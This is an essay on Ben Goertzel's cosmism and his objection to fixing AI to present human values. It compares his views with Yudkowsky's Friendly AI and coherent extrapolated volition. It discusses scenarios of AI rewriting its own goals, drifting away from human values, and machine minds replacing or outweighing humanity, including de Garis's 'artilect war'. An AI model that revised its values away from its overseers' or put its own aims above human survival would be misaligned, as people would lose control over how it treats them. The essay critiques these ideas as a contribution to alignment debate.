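# Ben Goertzel's cosmist objection to aligning AI with present human values

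## Goertzel, Cosmism and the alignment proposals he opposed

Ben Goertzel is an AI researcher who works on artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can learn and reason across at least as wide a range of tasks as a person can. He has chaired Humanity+, which promotes using technology to enhance human beings, and was once director of research at the Singularity Institute for AI, the nonprofit that published the early proposals for safe advanced AI discussed below. Those proposals belong to what people now call alignment, the work of making an AI system pursue what its makers, or people at large, want or value. Goertzel objects to part of that aim. He holds that advanced AI should not be tied permanently to the values people hold today, and that people should be free to upgrade themselves, merge with AI and grow past the human condition.

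Goertzel states the outlook behind his objection most fully in *A Cosmist Manifesto* (2010). He says he became interested in its theme between the ages of six and nine, when he was reading science fiction alongside books on Asian history and the life of the Buddha, and felt that both pushed beyond everyday human reality. In mid-2009 he set out to write a few pages of notes, which grew into a series of blog entries. He drafted these in a few 18-hour days, then revised them over the following months and published them as a book. The book has no references, and Goertzel warns that he may not agree with all of it in a decade, or even a month.

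### Three meanings of cosmism

Goertzel took the word "cosmism" from others. Historians of Russian thought use it for a loose set of writers and scientists of the late nineteenth and early twentieth centuries. Nikolai Fedorov, a religious philosopher, taught that the highest duty of the living was to bring their dead ancestors bodily back to life. Konstantin Tsiolkovsky, a pioneer of rocketry, believed that colonising space would perfect the human race and make it immortal. The art journal e-flux names Fedorov as the founder and divides the rest into a scientific and a religious branch. But George M. Young, in *Navigating Spaceship Earth*, points out that these thinkers did not regard themselves as a school, and that their common themes show only in retrospect. According to *On the question of the history of the formation of Russian cosmism*, it is a mistake to call Fedorov the ancestor of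 the others, since only his own followers shared the hope of raising the dead. Goertzel's brief history, in which the term itself starts with the Russians in the mid-1800s, is therefore too simple. This matters little, because he sets the details of earlier uses aside. He does keep one of Fedorov's ideas. The list of ten convictions near the front of the *Manifesto*, which the futurist Giulio Prisco first drafted, includes resurrecting the dead by "copying them to the future".

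Hugo de Garis, a builder of "artificial brains" and a friend of Goertzel's, used "Cosmist" in a narrower and darker sense. In *The Artilect War*, de Garis (2001) predicted that the central political question of this century would be whether to build "artilects", machines trillions of trillions of times more intelligent than people. He called supporters Cosmists and opponents Terrans. Cosmists see building artilects as humanity's destiny and refusing to build them as a "cosmic tragedy", because refusal would freeze evolution at the human level. Terrans reply that artilects might come to regard people as people regard mosquitoes, and that the risk is zero only if nobody ever builds one. De Garis admits that he feels both awe and terror at the prospect.

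In a later conference paper with the same title as his book, *The Artilect War*, de Garis also describes a party of Cyborgs, who want to become artilects themselves by adding components to their brains. He forecasts a war that kills billions. He usually ends his talks by asking the audience whether humanity should build artilects at the risk of being wiped out by them, and the vote tends to fall between 60/40 in favor and 60/40 against. In this usage, a Cosmist is someone who answers yes.

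Goertzel's definition includes no such gamble. He calls de Garis's view generally harmonious with his own though not identical, and in a comment on his blog draft, *What Is Cosmism?*, he rejects the prediction of a war between Cosmists and Terrans. Under de Garis's classification, Goertzel would be at least as much a Cyborg as a Cosmist, since he expects people to merge with their machines as well as build them.

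Goertzel describes Cosmism as a practical philosophy of exploring, understanding and enjoying the cosmos "in its inner, outer and social aspects". By a practical philosophy he means a world-view and a set of values that guide people in actual life. He says nobody can prove such a philosophy correct; people either adopt it or don't. Adopting Cosmism means pursuing joy, growth and freedom for oneself and all beings, continuing to try to understand the universe from many perspectives, and taking nothing as axiomatic, so that every idea, belief and habit stays open to revision. The refusal of axioms bears most directly on alignment, because it leaves a person's values open to revision too. Goertzel applies it to Cosmism itself, saying that sufficiently advanced minds may find Cosmism about as silly as every other "legacy human" philosophy (legacy humans are people who stay biologically and mentally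 human), and he doubts he would mourn it.

Goertzel admits he chose the name "Cosmism" for lack of a better one. "Transhumanism" and "posthumanism" put the focus on humanity, which did not feel right to him. "Singularitarianism" committed him to one class of futures, and "futurism" was far too broad. His objection to transhumanism is also one of substance. Transhumanists, roughly, ask what technology can make of human beings, whereas Goertzel wants a philosophy in which humans are one of many possible kinds of mind.

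### Joy, growth and choice

An early version of Goertzel's definition referred only to living "in a positive way". In *Joy, Growth and Choice*, the blog draft of a chapter of the book, he explains that he later added values to specify what "positive" meant. He looked for values that hold beyond any one culture or species, and considered three essential but said the list was incomplete.

All three rely on his notion of a pattern. The *Manifesto* defines a pattern as a representation of something as something simpler. For example, the rule "double the last number" can represent a long list of numbers. Whether one thing is a pattern in another depends on which mind is judging simplicity.

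Goertzel defines growth as the creation of new patterns out of old ones. This requires some continuity, with old patterns expanding, improving and yielding new ones that go beyond them, even if a few must give way. A process that discarded everything and started again would not count as growth, however much novelty it produced.

Goertzel defines joy as the feeling of increasing unity or order. In his view, a mind feels joy when the patterns central to its working come together, and woe when they separate. He thinks a crack cocaine high is a real but short rush of unity, produced by shutting down important parts of the mind so that the rest can fuse. His definition also requires unity or order to keep increasing. Lottery winners get used to their luck, and Goertzel concludes that stasis of any kind does not lead to joy.

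Of Goertzel's values, only choice, which he also calls freedom, requires individual minds. A cosmos could contain growth and joy without any individuals, but valuing choice means valuing beings who decide. Those beings need intentions of their own, but not a mysterious free will.

These values can conflict. Goertzel imagines every mind opening itself completely to every other. This would produce a huge burst of joy, but it would also dissolve the individuals, leaving nobody to choose anything. He wonders whether even the joy would last, since new unity may need some separateness to start from. He has no formula for such conflicts. He advises trying to "obsolete the dilemma" by looking for a change of technology or perspective that removes the situation in which it arose.

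Goertzel (2010), in *Some Cosmist Principles*, treats joy, growth and choice as goals for other sentient beings and for the cosmos as well as for oneself. None of these goals is specific to human beings. Choice protects individuals, but a digital mind that makes its own decisions satisfies it as well as a person does. If patterns depend on who is judging, there is also no neutral way to count them. A human being and a much larger mind could then disagree about whether a given change was growth or loss, and the definitions would not settle the disagreement.

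### Friendly AI

In *Creating Friendly AI 1.0*, Eliezer Yudkowsky (2001), also of the Singularity Institute, used the term "Friendly AI" for systems that benefit people and do not harm them, even after improving themselves into superintelligences, minds far more capable than any human in nearly every field. He argued that safeguards that depend on the AI being unintelligent or misinformed would eventually fail, so safety had to come from the system's goals. In a blurb on the opening page, Goertzel called the work "the most intelligent writing about AI that I've read in many years".

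Yudkowsky divided the task into three problems. Content meant getting a particular decision right, acquisition meant building an AI that can learn what Friendliness is, and structure meant building one that wants to learn it. He thought that only structure was unique to Friendly AI, and that it was very important because programmers would almost certainly make mistakes about content, which an AI that wanted to learn could repair.

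In outline, the AI treats its programmers' statements as evidence about a goal it knows imperfectly, not as the definition of that goal. If a programmer types "You have been Fierndly" and then corrects the spelling, the AI learns to distinguish what she meant from what she typed. Later it learns to look for the factual errors behind her intentions, and then for the principles by which she chooses between moral beliefs. Eventually it can regard its own original design as the work of fallible people and correct that too. Yudkowsky wanted the system to rest on traits that nearly all humans share, so that it would not merely inherit its programmers' personalities. For the goal's content, he provisionally assumed "volition-based Friendliness", which meant causing no involuntary pain, death or alteration and trying to fulfil the requests of sentient beings.

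Yudkowsky's 2001 proposal already allowed the target of alignment to change. He wrote that if a later researcher worked out a better philosophy of the subject, a truly perfect Friendly AI would redesign itself accordingly. It would still have to match the intuitive parts of friendliness, such as not killing off humans.

### Coherent extrapolated volition

*Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (Yudkowsky, 2004) proposes a goal for such a system. In its opening example, a man called Fred wants a diamond and asks for box A, but the diamond is in box B. Giving him box A would follow his decision without getting him what he wants. Fred's volition is what he would choose if he knew where the diamond was. Under coherent extrapolated volition (CEV), an AI would work out the volition of humankind and act on it.

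The AI would first model what people would want if they knew more, as in the case of the box, and if they thought faster, which for Yudkowsky includes thinking better. It would then model what they would want if they were more like the people they wish they were. Suppose Fred intends to kill Steve out of hatred, but believes that hatred never justifies killing and hopes to outgrow his hatred. Fred's volition would then not include the murder. The AI must also model people as having grown up "farther together", because someone who made every decision alone in a padded cell would turn out differently from someone who lived and argued with others.

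Next the AI looks for agreement among these extrapolated wishes. It may act where they converge, but should leave options open and wait where they diverge. The strength and clarity of a preference count as well as the number of people who hold it, so a strong, settled preference of 10 per cent of humanity might counter a muddled one of 60 per cent. Yudkowsky also wanted it to take less agreement to prevent something than to bring it about, though in the same essay he had second thoughts about building that rule in from the start. For example, if our distant future selves would probably value cheesecake for reasons we cannot understand, the AI would have good reason to stop people destroying cheesecakes but little reason to fill our lives with them. The procedure also applies to itself, since people's wishes about how to extrapolate and interpret their wishes count too.

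CEV extrapolates from people's present wishes rather than freezing them. One of its stated purposes is to "encapsulate moral growth", and Yudkowsky, recalling that black Americans once had to ride at the back of the bus, asks which present customs will look as bad in a few years. He also asks whether the past should have a veto over the future, and imagines Americans of 1800, including most abolitionists, recoiling from the America of 2000. He argues that even the best future will contain something that horrifies people today, because things will get better. He therefore hesitates to appoint a "Last Judge" who would inspect the predicted outcome and perhaps call it off. CEV is also only an "initial dynamic", a first procedure for finding out what procedure humanity would want. It would replace itself if humanity wanted a different one, or shut down if humanity wanted none.

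CEV does fix its starting point. The extrapolation begins from the people alive when someone switches it on, the billions who "carry the seed complexity" of everything later. Yudkowsky concedes that the programmers' choice of starting point may have a huge effect on where the species ends up, and that handing decisions to humanity "is still a decision". He could imagine turning the world over to a volition nobody can now comprehend, but he would want a comprehensible reason for doing it. The complaint that CEV would preserve the morals of 2004 is mistaken, so any good objection Goertzel has must be to the human starting point and to the demand for a comprehensible reason.

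Goertzel only partly opposed the alignment proposals. In *Nine Ways to Bias Open-Source AGI Toward Friendliness*, Goertzel and Pitt (2012) also want Friendly AI, which they understand as AI that promotes human joy and growth while respecting human choice. They doubt that anyone can guarantee it. A proof would probably need large advances in mathematics and a formal definition of Friendliness, and it might also need a formal description of the physical world, so they aim instead to make Friendly AI more likely.

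Goertzel and Pitt also describe a rival to CEV. Suppose Bob Jones often longs to kill all Martians but deeply aspires to be non-violent. CEV would exclude the wish to kill because of Bob's aspiration. Goertzel's "coherent aggregated volition" would exclude it because the wish is presumably rare and does not fit a compact, consistent model of what humanity values. He and Pitt came to prefer the name "coherent blended volition" because readers kept taking the scheme for an average of people's views, when they meant a blend of the essential elements. The proposal is odd for a Cosmist because it extrapolates less than CEV and so keeps an AI nearer to people's present values. Their Cosmism is clearer in their remark that humanity has always changed, and that people with cell phones who cannot hunt would hardly look like the same species to their ancestors.

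### The three claims

Goertzel's objection consists of three claims. The first is that human values should stay open to change, so it would be wrong to fix them permanently in AI. He later supported this with his Value Evolution Thesis, the thesis that AGIs with human values and humans who upgrade themselves would drift towards similar ranges of future minds. The second is that human survival is not the highest value. The *Manifesto* has a chapter titled "Does Cosmism Advocate Human Extinction?", and in 2010 a reader of *What Is Cosmism?* asked whether a Cosmist would oppose mass killing if an equal number of machine minds replaced the dead. The third is a prediction that AI left free to grow is unlikely to wipe people out.

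Each of these claims could be true while the others were false. In 2004, for example, Yudkowsky believed both that human values ought to go on changing and that most AI built without great care would kill everyone.

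## The case against fixing human values in AI

Goertzel's first claim began as an engineering worry about which values would last in a machine that keeps rewriting its own code to become more intelligent. In an essay on AI morality, Goertzel (2002) guessed that general values would outlast specific ones, and that kindness to human beings was too specific. He had no experiments to go on and said more than once that he was speculating.

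### Abstract values before human ones

Goertzel describes a mind as having a few basic values at the top and many derived values below that apply them. For example, nearly all human cultures value human life, but they derive very different rules from it about capital punishment and abortion. He thinks that in any mind, abstract concepts tend to rank above concrete ones and control them. "Value human life" is a basic value for people, but for a machine that started out valuing life in general, it would be a derived rule with about the same standing that "value cows" has for us.

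Goertzel thought Yudkowsky's design for Friendly AI ranked its goals in the wrong order. Yudkowsky put a concrete value, being good to humans, at the top, and treated goals such as creating new ideas as means to it. Goertzel expected a self-modifying mind to overturn that ranking before long. In his own system, Novamente, he built in values that a program can measure from the start, such as creating new patterns, knowing a diverse set of them and preserving useful old ones. He called life and happiness "Hard" values because a new system has no concept of either. Teachers would have to instil them, for instance by giving the system pleasure when it was around happy people.

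The values Goertzel thought most likely to last do not include concern for anyone's wellbeing, a problem he partly recognized. He warned that a system might reach superhuman intelligence without ever learning to tell whether a person is happy, and devote itself to mathematics or weather data instead. Durability also does not make a value good. Two years later, he remarked that a lust for power would probably survive self-modification too, because it is simple and abstract.

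Goertzel (2004) made that remark in *Encouraging a Positive Transcension*, where he added a moral argument to the engineering one. He reached his preferred principle, "Voluntary Joyous Growth", by fixing problems in simpler versions. Maximising happiness alone might produce a universe consisting of one endless orgasm, with no minds left in it. Adding growth rules out that stasis, but it also gives an AI a reason to replace people, who are far from maximally happy, with something better. He therefore added choice, but not as an absolute. Where two beings' wills conflict, the principle favours whichever choice leads to more happiness and growth overall, and a superintelligence could presumably make a strong case for its own choice.

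Goertzel objected to basing AI's values on "humaneness", Yudkowsky's word for what humans wish they were. He argued that if people were asked, after careful thought and discussion, which human traits they approve of, most would include belief in God, which he considers harmful on the whole. At many points in history, most people also thought slavery ethical. Asking what wiser humans would wish for doesn't solve the problem, because somebody has to decide what counts as wiser.

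Goertzel's own principle of joy, growth and choice faces the same difficulty. He admitted that these values fit modern urban America better than they fit China, Arabia or the Mbuti, and that he was projecting his own culture onto the future. Philip Sutton read a draft and noticed that the list left out preserving what already exists. Goertzel named this value "Nostalgia" and said it was not very important to him. People who do value preservation have as yet no reason to prefer his principle to humaneness.

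### A moving target

By 2015 Goertzel was arguing less from what would survive in a machine and more from human history. He did so in an essay on the website of the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies, or IEET. In outline the argument runs:

1. Human values have always changed.
2. No agreed core survives the changes.
3. The cultures that dominate today already seek to go beyond themselves.
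4. So holding AI to today's values would stop a process that people with those values would otherwise endorse.

Goertzel's first premise, that human values change, is hard to deny. Today's values differ greatly from those of 2,000 or 200 years ago, and he thinks they differ substantially even from those of 20 years ago. His second premise is that human values have no fixed core, since people keep changing their minds about what the core is. A century or two ago, most would have named faith in God. Today even atheists may name family values, but the family may disappear too if medicine cures death and engineering replaces ordinary reproduction. He pictures human values as an irregular, changing shape with several centres rather than a sphere with a fixed middle.

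This premise is the weakest of the three. Disagreement about the core of human values does not show that there is none, just as centuries of disagreement about what heat was did not show that heat didn't exist. Goertzel himself had written in 2002 that nearly all cultures value human life, and had suggested that protecting children might be a basic human value with biological roots. That would be at least a thin core. The third premise is also narrower than it seems. He grants that some cultures, including those of Aboriginal Australians, have kept fairly steady values, but sets them aside because they are not the dominant ones, even though dominance doesn't make a culture's values better.

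Goertzel illustrates where open-ended change might lead by imagining a person who gradually upgrades their own brain by biological or cyborg means. The person discusses each change honestly with a community of others and accepts only changes that seem good by their own values. Their close peers can undo any change that turns out to go radically against the values they share. Goertzel still expects the process to end in minds with values radically different from ours. The original person might find the final version outrageous or incomprehensible, even though each version was acceptable to the one before it.

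A simple calculation, which is not Goertzel's own, illustrates how small yearly changes can eventually replace almost all of a person's values. Suppose one could list everything a person values, and that each year a random 1 per cent of the list is replaced with something new. Each year's list then shares 99 per cent of its items with the previous year's, but the share of the original list that remains after *n* years is 0.99 to the power *n*, which is about 37 per cent after 100 years and under 1 per cent after 500.

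The peers' veto does not stop this change, because they compare each version only with recent ones, and their own values are changing too. If they kept a copy of the original list and rejected any version that shared less than half of it, they would halt the process in year 69. The figures also assume that everything on the list can change. If a fifth of it never changed, 49 per cent of the original would remain after 100 years, and the share would never fall below 20 per cent. The thought experiment therefore leads to near-total change only if one already assumes that nothing on the list is permanent.

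In *Approximate Goal Preservation Under Recursive Self-Improvement* (2020), Goertzel considers whether such drift would ever stop. He imagines an AI with a goal G that has three parts: bring about a world rich in joy, growth and choice; create an improved goal G₁ in the spirit of G; and fulfil G₁. Because G₁ contains the same instruction, the AI produces a series of goals G, G₁, G₂ and so on. Each improvement adds something, so that G₁ = G + H, where H has some complexity of its own. For the series to stop changing, it would have to reach a goal that contains itself as well as the addition H. This is possible for infinite objects. For example, putting a 1 in front of an endless list of 1s leaves the list unchanged.

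Goertzel sketched a way of measuring the distance between goals. By this measure, he thought, the successive goals of an AI that keeps improving itself plausibly approach a limit. He compared the process to the Koch snowflake, a fractal drawn by adding ever smaller triangles to the sides of a triangle. The first few drawings look quite different from one another, while the hundredth and the next are nearly identical. Very advanced minds might similarly keep the spirit of their goals as they improve themselves. But he knew of no reason to expect that an AI starting with roughly human goals would avoid radical drift.

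If the sketch is right, an AI's values change most at the beginning, when human values are at stake, and settle down later. The AI would end up with nearly fixed values that are not ours. Anyone who objects to fixing present human values in AI then has to explain why it is better to let a later set become fixed.

### The Value Evolution Thesis

Goertzel answers that careful human beings would drift too. He develops this idea into the Value Evolution Thesis in the IEET essay, where it applies only under several conditions. The AGI begins at about human level and genuinely holds some common variety of human values, an assumption he defends separately with his Value Learning Thesis. It improves itself cautiously, studying each change beforehand and reversing obvious mistakes. Its values also include substrate independence, the view that a mind's pattern of structure and activity matters more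 than the material it runs on.

Goertzel's thesis is that if an AGI and a population of humans have roughly the same values and improve themselves with similar care, the probability distribution of future minds descending from the AGI would closely resemble that of minds descending from the humans.

Goertzel compares distributions because nobody can predict where one line of self-improvement will end, whether it starts from a person or a machine. One can still ask which kinds of mind are likely to result from each and whether the odds are similar. He expects them to be, because the humans and the AGI would hold the same values and regard themselves as basically the same sort of being, and so would tend to change themselves in the same ways. He calls this an unusual kind of human-friendliness, and the only kind one can sensibly ask for.

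Goertzel names two ways the thesis could fail. The first is that the material a mind is made of matters, in which case humans and AGIs would change in different ways whatever they believed about their similarity. He thinks this unlikely. The second is chaos, in the mathematical sense that tiny initial differences grow into enormous ones. He replies that the difference between a person and an AGI with similar values should matter no more than the difference between two people whose values differ moderately. Chaos would then scatter the descendants of both very widely, but the two distributions could still match.

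This saves the thesis but makes it much less reassuring. If humans and AGIs might both end up with almost any values, knowing that their odds are the same tells people little about whether they would like the result. The risk also depends on how many separate lineages there are. Suppose, for illustration, that one lineage in ten ends in something everybody today would call monstrous. Thousands of separate human lineages would then produce a mixed but mostly tolerable world, while a single dominant AGI would carry a one-in-ten chance that the whole world is monstrous. In *Superintelligence*, a long review of Nick Bostrom's book of the same name, Goertzel (2015) expects open-source development to make it more likely that several AGIs emerge and have to coordinate, which would reduce this danger without removing it.

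### Open-ended intelligence

Goertzel's confidence that values will keep changing draws heavily on the theory of "open-ended intelligence." David Weinbaum (also known as Weaver) and Viktoras Veitas describe this as a process in which many different interacting agents reach higher and higher levels of coordination, with no goal given in advance. In the review, Goertzel contrasts it with the view of intelligence as the pursuit of reward, which he attributes to Bostrom and Yudkowsky. He points out that people's goals shift constantly and have only a limited influence on what they do.

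Goertzel's best example is a developing child, who gets better at pursuing existing aims but also comes to care about fundamentally different things. An AI that must go on maximising its original goals, whatever it learns, cannot develop in this sense. The goals that programmers give to OpenCog, his open-source AGI project, may in the end serve only to start the system's own self-organising intelligence. He therefore asks how people can take part in the next phases of intelligence and "genuinely feel we are part of what is to come", and no longer asks how to guarantee that an AGI keeps its initial goals for ever.

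In *Open-Ended Motivations for AGIs, Humans and Beyond*, Goertzel balances two aims. Individuation means maintaining oneself as a distinct individual in an uncertain world with limited resources. Self-transcendence means growing into something broader that one's earlier self could not have understood. Stability can prevent growth, and radical growth can break up the individual, but a weak individual may lack the strength to transform itself. Goertzel calls the joint aim paradoxical and describes it with paraconsistent logic, which tolerates contradictions. He writes that for anyone who is really growing, it is both true and false that their future self is the same as their past self.

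Goertzel connects self-transcendence with growth, and individuation with joy and choice. He also concludes that a mind that reasons fast but has little memory will tend to change in jumps, because it forgets the steps by which it altered itself. With more memory relative to its processing speed, it would experience its changes as more continuous. This might help an engineer who wanted values to change gradually.

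The theory does not require concern for others. A tyrant could be a robust individual who keeps growing. Goertzel therefore adds the goal of enabling individuation and self-transcendence for all systems, but he suggests only tentatively that the universe may tend that way. If it does not, somebody has to give an AI that goal and make sure the AI keeps it, which means the open-ended programme needs at least one fixed value.

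Goertzel also tends to move from claims about what will happen to claims about what ought to happen. In the review, he writes that intelligence will open up its possible routes of development however much people try to close them off. If that is true, nobody can fix an AI's values, and there is little point in objecting to the attempt on moral grounds. But the change would not be good just because it was inevitable, any more than an inevitable illness would be.

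### Whether value is fragile

Yudkowsky had made this point in *Value is Fragile* (2009). He would welcome a galactic civilisation full of beings whose pleasures and life stories he could never understand, and says the future will look like this if things go right. But he thinks this will happen only if the goal systems that shape the future inherit human morals and "metamorals" reliably and in detail. Metamorals are, roughly, the standards by which people revise their morals.

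Yudkowsky argued that losing a single ingredient of human values could ruin everything. A mind with nearly all human values except boredom might find one excellent experience and replay it forever. Another might value the feeling of discovery or love but not care whether it had discovered or loved anything. A third might make real discoveries but place no value on experience, so nobody would be there to enjoy them. Yudkowsky was not sure that this last mind is possible.

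Yudkowsky's argument bears directly on Goertzel's appeal to history. People who call the abolition of slavery progress are judging it by some standard. Without a standard, no departure from human morals could count as improvement rather than decay, and Yudkowsky holds that this standard exists only in human brains. On this view, moral progress happens when people revise their morals by their metamorals, the standards they use to judge moral change.

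This is also a fair description of Goertzel's brain-upgraders, who inherit their values one step at a time, accepting each change because it seems good by their present values. The two men disagree mainly about how reliable each step must be, and Yudkowsky has the stronger argument here. In the 1 per cent illustration, a mind that lost its dislike of repetition in year 40 would have no reason to want it back in year 41.

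Goertzel can reply that joy, growth and choice give the change a direction. But Yudkowsky argues in his essay that short words like these hide a great deal of human detail. He describes a self-described citizen of the cosmos who would still want there to be sentient beings who have enjoyable and varied experiences and who learn, discover and choose freely, which is very nearly Goertzel's list.

Goertzel gives two answers, which are in tension. In the 2015 review he says that nobody needs to reduce the values to short formulas, since an AGI would learn their full complexity by living among people. This answers the charge of vagueness, but it means accepting Yudkowsky's condition that the AGI must inherit a great deal from humans. Elsewhere he says that joy, growth and choice are "universal attractors", patterns that tend to arise in many complex systems. In the IEET essay, however, he admits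 that such values are so abstract that they probably include many value systems we would find abhorrent. Joy, growth and choice would therefore protect what people care about only if the AGI were carefully taught what people mean by those words.

In a companion post to *Approximate Goal Preservation Under Recursive Self-Improvement*, Goertzel tried a more formal standard. He calls a value system coherent if the best state of a whole always consists of the best states of its parts:

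best(A # B) = best(A) # best(B)

where # joins two separate things. Living for the moment fails this test, because taking the most pleasure now seldom brings the most pleasure over a lifetime. He argues that coherent value systems are more efficient and will probably dominate among superintelligences. Yet a mind that cared only about the number of paperclips would pass. To fill a region with as many paperclips as possible, one fills each half with as many as possible. Coherence restricts the form of a value system and leaves its content open.

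Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025) starts from the view that only a narrow range of likely futures captures most of the value people could achieve, unless they make serious, coordinated efforts to reach the best ones. This fragility need not lead to despair or count against change as such. Aircraft are common even though very few ways of shaping metal produce one, because engineers set out to build them. On this view, people may change their values a good deal, provided that someone deliberately guides the change.

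### Who does the growing

Yudkowsky designed coherent extrapolated volition to allow for moral growth, so these arguments do not show that it would freeze values. Goertzel's stronger objection concerns who does that growing.

Ben Goertzel makes this objection in *Coherent Aggregated Volition* (2010) by rewriting Yudkowsky's story of Fred and Steve. In Goertzel's version, Fred decides to marry Susie. The AI looks into his mind, finds that she attracts him because she reminds him of his mother, predicts that a more mature Fred would be disgusted, and concludes that he doesn't really want to marry her. Goertzel says he would be extremely wary of any being that overruled him in this way. He argues that part of being Fred is finding out for himself that he doesn't love Susie in the right way. There may also be many possible future Freds, depending on chance and circumstance, and no obvious way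 to average them.

In Goertzel's alternative, coherent aggregated volition, each person's goals and beliefs together form a "gobs". A computer would search for a single gobs that scores well on four measures: logical consistency, compactness, average similarity to the gobses people hold, and the evidence for its beliefs. The result would evolve along with humanity, but it would keep more of humanity's faults than Yudkowsky's scheme would. Someone must decide how to average and how to weigh the four measures, and different choices give different answers. Goertzel regarded this as desirable, though in 2020 he wrote that he had never been entirely happy with such variations on Yudkowsky's idea.

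Goertzel's 2010 post also reports experiments with PLN, his probabilistic reasoning system. He gave it inconsistent sets of beliefs and repaired them one belief at a time. Sometimes he ended up with beliefs very far from the original set, even though a consistent set was close to it. He took this as a warning about CEV. The brain-upgraders he described five years later also end up far from where they started through a series of small repairs, but he accepts that outcome. The difference must be that the upgraders live through their own changes, whereas CEV computes where Fred would end up and acts on it.

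A defender of CEV can answer that the procedure also follows people's wishes about how to apply it. If people want to make their own mistakes in love, CEV should let them. Even so, Goertzel's complaint is stronger than the argument that human values are a moving target, because it would hold even if human values had a core and the AI predicted Fred perfectly.

The complaint also counts against part of Goertzel's own position. When an AGI rewrites its values, the people around it do not go through that change themselves. If it has power over them, its new values come to them from outside, just as the verdict on Susie comes to Fred. The complaint therefore gives people a strong claim to revise their own values, but an AI a much weaker claim to revise the values that guide how it treats people.

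## Whether Cosmism gives up on human survival

Goertzel's second claim is that human survival is not the highest value. He defends it in the *Manifesto*'s short chapter on whether Cosmism advocates human extinction. He admits that joy, growth and choice could all exist in a universe without people. But these values don't require people to disappear, and abolishing humanity by force would seriously violate choice. He wants people to deliberately turn themselves into something more joyful.

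In Goertzel's Cosmism, nobody may force legacy humans to transform, but legacy humans may not diminish the joy, growth and choice of others. He expects that these three values will always need some balancing, since the universe may not allow anyone to maximise them all at once. He takes the ban on forced transformation seriously, writing elsewhere in the book that imposing immortality on people who don't want it is nearly as bad as imposing death on people who want to live.

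### The hypothetical choice

Goertzel then compares two imaginary worlds: a static, depressing, fascist one dominated by people, and a joyful, growing, free one without people. He thinks a Cosmist would obviously prefer the second. He values humans as sentient beings and complex systems of patterns, but does not consider them uniquely important. If their persistence "violently contradicted higher, broader values", he would put those values first.

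The two worlds being compared differ both in whether they contain people and in how good life is. Preferring the free world therefore doesn't show that a world is better without people, or even just as good. A fairer test would compare two equally joyful worlds, only one of which contains people. Goertzel does not discuss such a pair, but his defence of choice suggests he would prefer the world with people.

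The example does support the modest claim that something could outweigh human survival. Anyone who would rather see humanity end than suffer torture forever already agrees with that. Milder cases are more controversial, such as a choice between a human world no worse than today's and a vastly more joyful world without humans. The word "violently" suggests that Goertzel would not sacrifice people for a small gain, but he gives no rule for how large the gain must be.

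Goertzel also stipulates that the world without people is joyful and free, which nobody facing a real decision could know in advance. If Yudkowsky is right that losing one part of human values could ruin the future, people might give up their existence for a world with no joy in it. So someone could accept Goertzel's ranking of the two worlds and still refuse ever to act on it.

Goertzel considers the dilemma extremely unlikely to arise, because humans will be too weak compared with transhuman minds to disturb the joy of the future universe much, even if they wanted to. When asked whether he would stop his work if he knew that AI would directly harm a massive number of people, he answered mainly that a path to AGI that requires massive destruction is probably a poor one, and that a better path can be found. This leaves open what he would do if nobody found one.

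Goertzel treats human extinction as something to avoid. Many uncoordinated groups are developing powerful technologies, some for military ends, so he sees a strong but not unassailable argument for developing beneficial versions quickly, before someone else's version kills everyone. If a benevolent committee controlled all research, he writes, it would almost surely make sense to manage these technologies very differently.

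Goertzel offers no guarantee of human welfare. His gut feeling is that a permanent guarantee after the Singularity, the point at which machine intelligence rapidly grows beyond human understanding, would be "bloody hard to come by". Nearly guaranteeing a peaceful "controlled ascent" for people who want to increase their mental powers gradually seems more feasible to him. This means the people closest to a guarantee are those who agree to stop being human, and he offers nothing comparable to those who stay human.

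### Ways of leaving the human condition

Goertzel expects the vast majority of people to transform themselves once they can. The mildest of the several routes he describes is the brain-computer interface, hardware plugged into the brain. It might first add senses, such as night vision or data straight from weather satellites, and later give people instant use of calculators and encyclopedias. People with linked brains could exchange thoughts and emotions directly. The devices might also improve self-control. A student could program one to hold their attention on an exam for eight hours, and a person who keeps falling for the wrong partners could program one to make better partners attractive.

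Such links might also join people and AIs into a collective intelligence that Goertzel calls a "global brain". Those who plugged in directly would perhaps give up much of their individuality and gain a feeling of oneness with a greater mind. Others could keep more of their individuality and use the global brain as people use the Internet, through their phones, cars and household appliances. If the global brain became conscious of itself while its human members also remained conscious of themselves, he would call it a "mindplex". Joining would be optional in a free society, though he thinks nearly everyone would join.

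The most radical route is uploading, which means moving a mind from the brain into a computer or robot. Goertzel suggests engineers might transfer the brain into a simulation one neuron at a time, then let the simulated brain slowly become less human. He prefers this to rebuilding a person from their writings and videos, which replaces the old patterns with very similar new ones instead of letting the old ones grow. He also concedes that a human mind in an ordinary computer might quickly drift into a nonhuman state, because minds depend on bodies, so it might need a substitute body that feels human but decays more slowly.

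### Whether a changed lineage has survived

Goertzel imagines living for a billion years and changing by 1 per cent a year, and wonders in what sense the resulting being would be him. His test of survival requires that the mind change smoothly, that the self feel at each stage that it is preserving itself, and that the contents of the mind really do carry over from one stage to the next. He calls this "continuity enough", and it does not require any of the original to remain.

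The continuity test limits how fast a mind can change and still survive. When a mind changes too fast to feel itself changing, the experience is of one mind dying and another being born in the same vehicle. Goertzel imagines some minds giving up continuity and advancing quickly while others keep it and transcend more slowly. He would let each mind decide for itself as far as possible.

Goertzel's concern with the continuity of selves sets him apart from people who would simply hand the future to machines. Without continuity, he writes, selves "vanish and are replaced". An AI that engineers build from scratch doesn't continue anyone's self, so humanity would have failed Goertzel's test if such AIs inherited the world after the last people died.

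Gradual ascent passes the test, but the test compares only neighbouring stages and leaves out the total change. Ćirković (2026), in *The penalty of Adams*, an essay defending transhumanism against two recent critics, calls birds "living dinosaurs". In that sense the dinosaurs survived, although *Tyrannosaurus* did not. People who care about having descendants could likewise say that humanity had survived a complete transformation, but people who want creatures who raise children, tell jokes and grow old together to continue existing could not.

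Ćirković argues that "disappear" should mean vanishing without trace. On his account, humanity would not disappear by becoming a posthuman form that kept all human values, knowledge and creativity and added more. This standard is reasonable, but the minds Goertzel envisions would not meet it. Goertzel expects careful self-improvement to end in values radically different from ours, so the later selves would continue from the earlier ones without keeping their values.

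Émile Torres, a philosopher who studies the ethics of human extinction, doubts that uploading preserves even the self. In *Digital Eugenics and the Extinction of Humanity*, Torres (2025) points out that anyone could copy an uploaded mind. If one copy were in France and another in China, and both were you, you would be in two places at once. Torres concludes that selves cannot be duplicated and that an upload would therefore be someone else.

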